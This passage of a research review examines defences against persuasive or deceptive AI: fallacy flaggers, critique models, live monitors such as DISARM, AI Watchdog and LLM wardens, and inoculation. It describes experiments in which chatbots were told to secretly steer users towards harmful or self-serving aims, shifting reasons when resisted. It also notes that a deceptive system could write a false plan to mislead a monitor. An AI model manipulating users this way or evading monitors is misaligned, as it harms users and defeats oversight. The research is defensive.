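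Flags are much less useful if the judge treats any flag as a reason to reject the whole argument. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and the flagger's mistakes are independent of each other. A sound argument then has a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of getting no flags. A judge who rejects every argument with a flag will reject 88% of the sound ones, along with 97% of those that have one wrong step. The judge's d′ is then about 0.76, compared with 2.12 for the flagger on individual steps, because the judge ignores how many flags there are and whether they are correct.

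False flags also affect how people treat later flags. Someone who checks ten flags and finds seven mistaken may stop checking, as physicians do when they get too many alerts, and will then miss the true flags. People who can't tell a true flag from a false one are worse off, because they can only believe all the flags or ignore them all.

Unflagged errors cause a different problem. In the example, only about 1.2% of unflagged steps are wrong, so the judge can reasonably trust them more than before. But any remaining error is in the steps the judge has least reason to reread. Suppose a judge notices 40% of errors when reading alone and 60% of the errors that are flagged. If the system flags 80% of errors and the judge checks only flagged steps, the judge finds 48% of all errors, a small improvement. If the system flags only half of the errors, the judge finds 30% and does worse than without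 flags. With these numbers, flags help only when the system catches more than two-thirds of errors, and a persuader that learns to avoid flags will lower that share.

### How well models detect fallacies

Tests of language models suggest that false flags are a bigger problem than missed fallacies. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark SmartyPat-Bench from 502 joke questions on a Reddit forum for bad science, such as why meteors always land in craters. They tested nine models on these questions mixed with 502 sound sentences from the web. The models missed almost none of the fallacies but flagged many of the sound sentences. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start on a flat board as too general.

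Models that reason at length before answering tended to flag sound sentences more often than models that don't, although they were generally better at naming the type of fallacy. The researchers suggest that a model asked to look for fallacies may assume there is one. Joke questions are also unlike most arguments people take seriously, and the nine models are now old.

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) offers a deeper explanation for false flags. Many fallacies are misuses of a sound pattern of reasoning. Citing a climatologist about the climate is a reasonable appeal to an expert, while citing a talk-show host about it is the fallacy called appeal to authority. To tell them apart, a detector has to check whether the person cited is an expert on the subject. A detector that has only learned to recognise the pattern will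 flag both.

Existing benchmarks rarely expose this mistake because they contain few sound arguments of the relevant kind. Annotators found only 3 in a sample of 183 items that four benchmarks counted as non-fallacious. Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write sound arguments that used the same patterns as known fallacies. They tested a small classifier trained on one of the benchmarks and three general-purpose models:

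| Detector | Ordinary non-fallacious comments flagged | Sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (ModernBERT) | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

A second test checked whether the pattern was responsible. For each fallacy, the researchers had the model write an argument on the same topic using a different pattern. The trained classifier labelled 86% of these arguments with the fallacy that matched their new pattern, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise patterns but not to tell whether an argument used them properly. All three general-purpose models showed the same tendency, including Qwen, whose overall flag rate hardly changed.

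The rates are less reliable than the tendency behind them. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it contained, both Claude models flagged the ordinary comments *more* often than the sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern. The models also answered without reasoning first. Singh and colleagues warn that their figures don't predict a detector's error rate in everyday use. As a rough guide, if 5% of passages were faulty and a system flagged 24% of the sound ones, only about 18% of its flags would be right even if it caught every fault.

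It isn't clear that models are better at spotting fallacies than attentive people. In the experiment on source labels, Nahar and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the comments. The labels made little difference to the models' ratings, which is an advantage over people. But the gap between average ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude, 1.2 for Gemini, and about 1.4 for people who saw no label. Models and people may use the scale differently, so this doesn't prove that the people were better judges. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, and the models towards appeals to nature and tradition, so flags might still help with some of the fallacies that people miss.

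An argument may also persuade the model that is checking it. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that they had answered correctly and where a bare false claim hadn't changed their answer. Each model then saw up to three fallacious arguments for the false claim. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided switching to the wrong answer in only 39% of cases when the arguments appealed to authority. DeepSeek-V3 avoided it in 74% of cases with the same kind of argument and in 90% across all ten kinds. These are older models, and the arguments contained invented facts as well as bad logic, so the fallacies may not explain all of the switching.

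### Skeptik, a flagger for news articles

*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that flags possible fallacies in online news. It sends an article's text to a language model along with definitions and examples of nine fallacies. The model returns sentences that may contain a fallacy, with a reason for each. Skeptik underlines those sentences in colour and draws a line from each to a tag that names the fallacy.

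Clicking a tag opens an explanation with three levels of detail. The first is a brief account of why the passage may mislead, the second adds evidence, and the third prepares the reader for similar claims elsewhere. Readers can also question the model in a chat window. The flags use tentative wording, such as "This may be an example of...", because the designers expected some of them to be wrong.

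Fifty people recruited online explored three articles annotated by Skeptik and filled in a survey. On a five-point scale, they rated its fallacy detection 4.14 on average, its annotations 4.21 and its explanations 4.00. They liked the tool, but it's unclear whether it improved their judgement, because they didn't have to judge arguments with and without the flags. Five experts were also mostly positive. One said Skeptik had caught things they would probably have missed, while another warned that corrections can provoke a backlash.

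The researchers also ran the detector on 3,825 articles that analysts had already rated for reliability and bias. Less reliable articles had more flags per thousand words, with a correlation of about −0.3. This is weak evidence that the flags are accurate, because opinion pieces contain more argument than news reports, and a detector that reacted to any argumentative language could produce a similar correlation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the flagged passages contain real fallacies.

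One of the Skeptik paper's own examples looks like a mistaken flag. An article in *The Economist* noted that Iowa's caucuses, local meetings where party members choose candidates, have low attendance, and added that "Extreme cold during Iowa's fearsome winters can worsen the problem". Skeptik marked this as a hasty generalisation because the article did not also discuss the benefits of caucuses. But the sentence makes a modest claim about the weather's effect on attendance and doesn't generalise from a small sample. Wording the flag tentatively won't help a reader who takes it as a sign that the article is biased.

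### Highlights and written reasons when the AI is wrong

A flag with a reason attached should be easier to check than a flag alone, but the reason may also make a false flag more convincing. The tutoring experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues is relevant, although its highlights did not mark errors. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether tutors' messages to students counted as effective praise. They saw GPT-4's verdict, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time, either alone, with written reasoning, with highlights on the words GPT-4 identified as meeting the standard for good praise, or with both.

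Averaged over the two groups, participants made the following errors:

| What participants saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | – |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 0.41 |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% | 15% | 0.44 |
| Verdict and reasoning | 77% | 14% | 0.35 |
| Verdict, highlights and reasoning | 78% | 12% | 0.40 |

Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and significantly reduced underreliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either. The d′ values, calculated from the averages, hardly differ, so the reasoning made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict but no better at telling when it was wrong. People took almost twice as long to decide with highlights or reasoning as with the verdict alone, and neither significantly improved their overall accuracy.

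If error flags work the same way, adding a written reason would make people accept more flags, both true and false. That would be worthwhile if the flagger were accurate, but could do more harm than good when 70% of the flags are wrong. The comparison is limited, though, because GPT-4's highlights and reasons both defended its verdict, whereas a reason for an error flag can give the judge something new to check, such as a contradiction between two steps.

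### Written critiques by a second model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to describe flaws in summaries of texts, aiming to help people evaluate AI output that they would struggle to check alone. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Some of the summaries were written by people to mislead, so the result bears directly on deception. The researchers also found that models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to describe the flaws.

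In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained the model on programs into which people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported more that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

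This is the same trade-off as between t and f in the flag example. A critic that lists more problems will catch more real errors but also report more false ones. The researchers could adjust CriticGPT in either direction, and the best setting depends on how easily people can dismiss a false report. A programmer can often test a suspected bug by running the code, but a reader may have no such way to test an objection to a historical or political argument.

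*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a paper on correcting video descriptions, requires critiques to be accurate (they invent nothing), complete (they identify every error) and constructive (they explain how to fix each error). Accuracy and completeness tend to conflict when the critic is unsure. Constructiveness matters less to someone who only has to accept or reject a conclusion, but a proposed correction still gives them something specific to check.

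A model's critique can also be more useful than its verdict. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), most of the tested models rejected 89.6% to 96.2% of the definitions that the researchers had falsified, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 63.0%. It often pointed out what was missing from a definition and then accepted the definition anyway. Someone who read its reasoning could have caught errors that its verdicts missed.

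Critiques may also make judges think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the closer agreement could be due to chance. The critique could also have helped everyone notice the same real problems, or anchored them to the issues it raised. If it anchored them, adding more human reviewers would protect less than it seems to, because a mistake in the critique would mislead them all in the same way.

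### Arguments made only of true statements

Even a perfect fallacy detector would miss some misleading arguments. Suppose an AI system says a drug probably works because it helped patients in three well-run trials. The trials are real, and the conclusion is reasonable given that evidence, but the system has left out five equally good trials in which the drug did nothing.

The same text would be an honest summary if only the three trials existed. A detector that sees only the text has to give the same answer whether or not other trials exist, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. A larger model or better training in logic can't solve this, because the text doesn't show whether there are other trials.

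Omission can also hide errors inside a chain of reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) created flawed chains by contradicting earlier steps or leaving out key premises, among other changes. A careful reader can compare two contradictory statements, but a chain that is missing a premise can still seem plausible.

Skeptik flags cherry picking, which means presenting favourable evidence and ignoring the rest, but its designers note that detecting it requires information from outside the article. In one of their examples, an opinion piece argued against alarm over Greenland's melting ice by noting that annual loss had shrunk during parts of the past decade. Skeptik flagged this as cherry picking. Justifying that flag requires information about the longer trend, which a reader would have to look up to check the flag.

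Fan and colleagues suggest letting the system search for outside evidence. In the drug example, a search could find the five missing trials. But every argument leaves out almost everything known about its subject, so the system would have to decide which omissions change the conclusion. To do that, it would have to weigh the evidence on the drug, which would give the judge a second AI conclusion to assess.

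## Monitors that alert the user during a conversation

The flags in the previous section mark a finished text. By the end of a conversation, the user may already believe something false, so a live monitor has to raise its flags while the conversation is still going on.

### What changes in a conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can try a new reason when one fails, and the user's objections show it which ones to drop. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an experiment in which an AI broker secretly promoted one of three simulated investment funds. A participant kept defending a different fund because its average payoff was higher. According to the monitor's note, the broker then played down the importance of averages and exaggerated the appeal of the promoted fund's best and worst outcomes. The clearest warning sign was that the broker kept giving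 new reasons for the same fund, which someone who read only its latest message would have missed.

Misleading replies also come mixed with helpful ones. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their monitor, AI Watchdog, they scripted 10 of a chatbot's 28 replies to be manipulative and had it answer helpfully in the rest. A user who has just received good advice about museums has some reason to trust the next reply about hotels. A general warning shown once before the conversation, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, doesn't identify which replies to doubt.

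### The parts of a monitor

In a typical monitor, a separate model checks each chatbot reply for manipulative tactics, sometimes using the whole conversation up to that point, and usually names any tactic it finds. The interface then alerts the user but leaves the reply unchanged. The model has to be separate because users can't rely on a manipulative chatbot to flag its own manipulation.

Designers have to decide when the alert appears, how much it explains and whether the user must respond to it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. They rarely used a panel that listed every tactic found so far, which they described as overwhelming, but they did read short tags under individual replies. The first warning sometimes appeared before they had finished reading the reply it was about. The final version therefore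 interrupts the user only once, after a delay, and shows more detail only if the user clicks for it.

Research on computer warnings supports both gentle and forceful designs. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people were much less likely to disregard a warning when it didn't interrupt another task. They also cite work in which security warnings that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

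### DISARM, a monitor with access to the persuader's plan

Smith and colleagues tested their interface, DISARM, on 488 American adults who asked an AI system for advice. Each person first rated, from 0 to 100, how true they thought eight statements were on subjects such as overwork and whether to trust companies with data. The system then offered two to four topics on which the person's belief and confidence were low, and the person chose one to discuss.

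The adviser was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from Google. The researchers told it to steer the user towards a harmful aim without revealing that it had one. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent it seven to ten messages. For 238 of them, a notice appeared after the third reply, warning that the adviser could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic had a tag. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same adviser without the notice or tags.

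| | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the agent's aim (0 to 100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| "Had good intentions" (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Plans to act on some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |
| Rise in confidence (0 to 100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 | 0.02 |

The 12-point difference in belief shift is much larger than the roughly two-point effect of Orchinik and Rand's warning, although the agents, topics and measures all differed. As in the political conversations, some of the 15.3 points may come from extreme first ratings becoming milder, but that would affect both groups equally. A more serious concern is that DISARM told participants which way the agent was pushing them, so some may have reported an unchanged belief to avoid looking manipulated.

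DISARM reduced trust in the agent's intentions more than it reduced plans to follow the advice. Smith and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive. People may have acted on what they had learned and still planned to follow some of the advice, since an adviser with bad motives can make sound suggestions.

The main limitation is that DISARM took its labels from the agent's private plan. Before writing each reply, the agent committed in that plan to at most one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden incentives. Smith and colleagues call this an oracle design, meaning that the interface has direct access to the answer a real monitor would have to work out. Nobody using an ordinary chatbot would have access to such a plan, and a deceptive system could write a false one.

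The researchers had first tried to get the labels from the text. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies, and a language model classified the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The model's agreement with the two researchers ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, barely above chance. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.352 to 0.486, so the tactics were hard for people to identify too. They had also made the agent subtler after the interviews, because people who could already see the manipulation had little use for the tags.

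DISARM's result therefore shows what alerts might achieve if they were nearly always right. The study had no honest agent, so the researchers could not measure false alarms or underreliance. A possible drawback is that DISARM lowers trust in AI assistants in general. After the researchers had revealed the agent's aim to everyone, belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind had fallen by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among people who used DISARM and by 0.06 among the others.

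### AI Watchdog, a monitor that works from the text

AI Watchdog used a classifier whose only input was the conversation. An animated dog beside the chat barked when the classifier detected one of five "dark patterns", the designers' term for manipulative interface features. The five patterns were flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, and encouraging something harmful. Each alert named the suspected pattern and included a question about the exchange, but no verdict.

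The 150 participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. After each manipulative reply, they made a choice that showed whether they had followed the chatbot's suggestion. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two others got live alerts. One of these groups could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

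| Group | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged by participants |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alerts, reply optional | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alerts, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with optional replies followed significantly fewer suggestions than the group without help. Of the people with optional replies, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help.

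With 30 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 points for the 18-point reduction. The nine-point difference between optional and required replies was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that optional replies work better. All four kinds of help lowered the rate by 9 to 18 points, and a larger experiment might find that they all work. The researchers had chosen flagging as their main outcome in advance, and no kind of help significantly increased it.

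Requiring a reply to alerts showed no sign of helping, contrary to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' prediction. They suggest that writing an answer may compete for the attention people need to examine the message. Going by the classifier's error rates, each person required to reply had to answer about 13 alerts in 28 turns.

Participants who followed fewer suggestions did not necessarily make fewer mistakes. The hotel choice included a clearly worse option, but in the flattery turns the chatbot complimented the user and then made a suggestion that may have been good. Participants followed 77% of those suggestions, the highest rate for any pattern. Someone who declined one because the dog barked may have avoided manipulation or lost a useful idea. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also counted 54 unanswered choices at the end of the tasks as refusals.

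The classifier agreed with the script on about 80% of turns. In the optional-reply group, it flagged nearly nine of the ten manipulative replies but also raised about four alerts on the 18 helpful ones, so roughly a third of its alerts were false. That share grows as manipulative replies become rarer, as it does for flags on written text when errors are rarer, and would reach about 93% if one reply in 50 were manipulative.

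This classifier did much better than the one Smith and colleagues tried, but it had an easier task. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write conspicuous lines, such as a claim to remember the smell of bread, and two human coders agreed well on which replies were manipulative (kappa 0.78). The classifier also had to identify only five categories instead of 17 tactics. The two experiments suggest that monitors can detect obvious manipulation in text but may struggle with the subtle kind, which people are more likely to miss.

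### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Participants in the AI Watchdog experiment could click an icon to flag any message they thought was manipulative. Eighty per cent flagged none of the ten manipulative replies, and the median number of flags was zero in every group. People with optional alerts flagged hardly more messages than people without help, and they didn't rate the conversation as more manipulative afterwards, yet they followed fewer of the chatbot's suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

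Another explanation is that flagging is a poor measure of noticing. Someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to click an icon to flag it. The people who had to write about every alert flagged the least, though they can hardly have missed the alerts. The ratings afterwards are harder to explain this way. People with optional alerts had each seen about a dozen of them, but their average rating was 3.1 on a scale from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). They may have dismissed many alerts as mistaken, or changed their choices without thinking much about why.

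People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In another, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly weaken it. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that an adviser's disclosure of a conflict of interest can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

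Participants' messages to the agent in the DISARM experiment seem at first to show the same gap. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from participants who used the interface. Participants showed no resistance in 40.5% of the messages, disputed what the agent had said in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that awareness does not always lead to active resistance.

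The count is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes messages sent before anyone had seen an alert. Conversations averaged about eight messages, and the alert appeared after the third reply, so over a third of the messages came before it. The researchers didn't classify messages from the group without DISARM, so there is no way to tell whether the alerts made people argue more. The more often participants went along with the agent, the further they tended to shift towards its aim (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more.

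Users can protect themselves without arguing with the chatbot, by quietly disbelieving it or closing the window. Leaving may be the most sensible response to a manipulative adviser, but the researchers couldn't observe it because neither experiment let participants leave early.

### LLM wardens and honest advisers

Wachowiak and colleagues gave participants honest advisers as well as manipulative ones. Their monitor, which they call a warden, is an ordinary language model told to watch for false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure after someone resists. It is given the whole conversation but not the adviser's private reasoning. After each turn, it either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with a warning and one concrete action to take. It can't block or change the adviser's messages.

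Each of the 120 participants made decisions in four scenarios. The adviser, Gemini 3 Flash, was honest in two scenarios and had a hidden goal in the other two. Some participants had a warden, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all four scenarios, and others never had one.

Manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Participants with honest advisers also made the right decision less often when there was a warden, by 8.6 percentage points.

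| Scenario | What the manipulative adviser wanted | Reduction in its success | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | Larger than average loss of right decisions |
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Larger than average loss of right decisions |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Users often offered single files or pasted text instead |
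| Board pitch | A bold strategy with a worse likely payoff | 38 points | More people chose the better option |

With the warden, H (the share of bad advice rejected) rose from about 35% to 70%, while F (the share of good advice rejected) rose by 8.6 points. Discernment must have improved unless F started below about 1.5%, which is unlikely for decisions like these. The warden is therefore closer to the invented defence B than most of the prompts and warnings covered so far.

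Even so, the warden does more good than harm only if more than about 20% of a user's advisers are manipulative, or more than about 5% if following a manipulator does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice. The estimate of how many right decisions are lost because of the warden is imprecise, since it comes from only 240 conversations with honest advisers. If the true number were twice as high, the 20% threshold would rise to about 33%. But not every lost "right decision" did harm. In the file scenario, someone who pasted the relevant text instead of opening a folder still got the job done with less risk.

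It isn't clear which part of the warden helped. Participants knew they had a security adviser, which may have worked as a general warning. The notes also pointed out manipulation and gave advice on the decision itself. For example, one participant in the investment scenario received advice to stick to expected-value calculations because these gave the best path to the goal. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having a second adviser who was right.

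Wachowiak and colleagues also tested the warden in 16,212 simulated conversations, with language models as the users and 14 scenarios instead of four. The warden reduced the manipulative adviser's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, and an honest adviser's success by 14.8 percentage points. Their adjusted averages imply that d′ rises from 1.94 to 2.37, so the simulated users became clearly better at telling the two advisers apart, but also more suspicious. The break-even point is about 40%, twice as high as with people.

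A warden didn't have to be as capable as the manipulator it monitored to be effective. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against the weakest wardens and 10.8% against wardens as capable as themselves. Their success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning. Instructing the simulated user to be sceptical also worked well, although several wardens did better. These comparisons are useful for choosing a design, but the simulated users followed the warden's advice extremely closely, so real people might respond less to a well-written note.

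The manipulative adviser had instructions to persuade the user, keep its messages short and sound natural. They didn't mention that another model, the warden, was monitoring the conversation. The simulated users also had instructions never to mention the warden's notes. In some conversations, the adviser received the user's personality scores and answers about programming, investing and chatbots. This had no significant effect on its success, though the human experiment may have been too small to detect one.

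### When the monitor is wrong

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a controlled evaluation in which live fact-checking helped people tell true claims from false ones without measurably adding to their mental effort. But a mistaken monitor could turn users away from accurate content. They had accepted the monitor's judgement in place of their own, and so relied too heavily on a second AI system.

The wardens' mistakes show how this can happen in an advice conversation. In the hiring scenario, an honest adviser raised doubts about the candidate a participant had chosen. The warden told the participant that the adviser was trying to overturn the decision, but an honest adviser should raise doubts when someone is about to make a mistake. In another conversation, the warden objected that a broker kept emphasising one fund, even though the broker was honest and the fund had the best expected return.

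Persistence and disagreement are weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest adviser may also press a user who is wrong. To distinguish that adviser from a manipulator pressing a user who is right, the monitor has to determine which option is better. In the investment scenario, it could calculate this from the payoffs. On a contested question of history or politics, a monitor that can't work out the answer may help the user defend whatever they already believe, as the forewarned people in Wood and Quinn's analysis seem to have done.

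Showing the monitor's confidence level may limit the harm from false alarms. In the simulations, wardens issued more than twice as many high-risk notes about manipulative advisers as about honest ones, while medium-risk notes were more common with honest advisers. A user who learned this could save most of their suspicion for high-risk notes, but nobody has tested whether people make that distinction.

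A monitor may do harm even when its alerts are right. Smith and colleagues warn of a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts users to manipulation but implicitly reassures them that it's safe to keep talking. They suggest that a monitor should sometimes advise the user to start again with another system, ask a person or stop altogether.

It also matters who owns the monitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that their alerts changed people's choices without making people report more awareness of manipulation, and that a company could use the same method to steer users. A monitor that reads every message could also reveal which users are easiest to influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend independent audits and a model that runs on the user's own device. AI Watchdog ran on the researchers' servers, but its classifier was an open-weight model, which anyone can download.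 A small local model is more plausible given the finding that weak wardens still help.

### Comparing the three designs

| | DISARM | AI Watchdog | LLM wardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 488 | 150 | 120 |
| Source of the alerts | The persuader's own plan | A classifier that judges one exchange at a time | A general-purpose model that sees the whole conversation |
| What the user sees | The tactic, the phrase and the possible hidden aim | The suspected tactic and a question | A short explanation with advice |
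| Outcome | Shift in belief | Choices after manipulative replies | Final decision |
| Honest advice in the experiment | None | 18 of 28 replies, with no results reported for choices after them | Half of the conversations |
| Main thing left untested | The same interface with labels that may be wrong | Whether false alarms led people to reject good suggestions | Whether the warning, its explanation or the second opinion did the work |

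The warden experiment provides the best evidence on discernment because it alone measured decisions with both kinds of adviser. DISARM has the most precise estimate of resistance to manipulation, but under conditions that no real monitor would have. AI Watchdog tested a realistic source of error. Its participants also made choices after some of the helpful replies, so comparing the choices that followed a false alarm with those that followed no alert would give a first estimate of underreliance.

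None of the experiments included a group that received alerts at random moments. Random alerts would make people just as aware that something might be wrong, but wouldn't indicate which replies to doubt. If they protected people as well as accurate alerts do, the benefit would come from general suspicion, which a one-sentence warning at the start might produce more simply. If accurate alerts did better, especially at preserving trust in honest replies, the monitor would be helping people tell which replies to doubt.

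## Inoculation: practising on weakened deception beforehand

Inoculation is meant to prepare people to resist misleading arguments on their own, whereas a monitor only helps while it is running. People see a weak version of a misleading argument and learn what is wrong with it and how to answer it, which should make stronger versions easier to reject. This gives them more than a forewarning, which only alerts them that something misleading may be coming.

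### McGuire's theory

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which use a weakened virus to make the body produce antibodies. He studied beliefs that hardly anybody questions, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He expected these beliefs to be especially easy to shake, because people who have never had to defend a belief have no answers ready when it is attacked.

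McGuire's treatment combined threat with refutation. The threat was making people realise that their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to prepare. For the refutation, they then read or wrote answers to a few weak objections. McGuire compared this with a "supportive defence", which only adds reasons for the belief. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise his main finding that a later, stronger attack shifted the beliefs of inoculated people less than those of people who had read only supporting statements or had no preparation.

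*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 tests of the theory. Inoculated people were more resistant to persuasion than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn found a slightly smaller effect, 0.38, for warnings alone, although the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Inoculation also worked better than supportive defences, and it protected people about as well against new objections as against the ones they had practised on. But people who felt more threatened did not become significantly more resistant, so threat may matter less than McGuire thought.

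In these experiments, inoculation succeeded if people kept the belief they started with, so it could presumably protect a false belief too, as a forewarning could. It also does little to help someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar subject and has no belief to protect. For these reasons, misinformation researchers now mostly teach people to recognise misleading techniques instead of defending particular beliefs.

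### An inoculation against one deceptive answer

The bus-tour answer about Planned Parenthood shows the difference. An inoculation could refute that one claim in advance, or it could teach the trick behind it, which is to support a claim with a specific detail that doesn't bear on it. The examples here are invented:

| Part | Against the claim | Against the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An AI system may tell you that Planned Parenthood announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". | An AI system may defend a false claim with details that are beside the point. |
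| Weakened example | "They must have announced it, because they have a bus." | "The council must have announced free ice cream, because its parks programme will visit six neighbourhoods." |
| Refutation | The organisation said nothing about such an event, and owning a bus doesn't suggest otherwise. | The programme may be real, but it doesn't show that anybody announced free ice cream. |
| Practice | Explain why a bus tour wouldn't settle the matter either. | Write a misleading answer of the same kind, then explain the gap in someone else's. |
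| Sound contrast | The organisation's own schedule is a good reason to believe in a bus tour. | "The council announced free swimming, because its minutes record the announcement." |

Refuting a specific claim gives the reader a definite answer, but someone has to know the falsehood in advance, and AI systems can write new ones on request. Teaching readers a deceptive technique could work on arguments nobody has seen before, as long as they recognise the technique in a new setting.

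The practice row makes this an active inoculation, in which people produce the refutation or the misleading argument themselves rather than only reading or watching, as they would in a passive one. The last row, which many inoculations leave out, is there because a judge who practises only on bad arguments could learn to reject anything with a specific detail in it.

### A game, YouTube videos and an Instagram advert

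The best-known active inoculation is *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. Players pose as fake-news producers who must gain followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. In the first large evaluation, from 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five posts before and after the game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that ratings of the three false posts fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones changed by at most 0.04. The players had volunteered for the survey, and there was no control group.

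Videos reach more people than games. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies, and ran some as YouTube adverts. In a quiz within a day of watching, viewers named the technique correctly about 5% to 10% more often than people who had not seen the video.

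Those figures come from *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger effect on Instagram. A 19-second advert warned British users aged 18 to 34 about emotional manipulation and showed them a made-up headline linking yoga to cancer. Between one and ten days later, users answered a two-option poll about another invented headline. Of those who had seen the advert, 59.6% recognised the emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of a control group. A second poll five months later found a similar gap.

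The 21-point difference probably overstates what the advert did. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full randomisation, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could receive the poll. The researchers reached 188,137 people in the control group to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 in the treatment group to get the same number. The treated users were therefore about four times as likely to respond, which suggests they were more engaged to begin with. The control group also did worse than guessing, so the question may have been confusing. The poll included no honest headline for comparison.

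### The dispute over suspicion and discernment

In the 2019 evaluation, belief in false posts fell much further than belief in true ones. Greater suspicion of all posts can produce this pattern without any improvement in discernment. Suppose a player accepts 95% of true posts and 36% of false ones, which gives a discernment score (d′) of about 2. The player then becomes more suspicious of everything, and accepts 87% of true posts and 20% of false ones. Acceptance has fallen by 16 points for false posts and 8 for true ones, but d′ is still about 2. The added suspicion changed fewer decisions about true posts because the player had been so sure of most of them.

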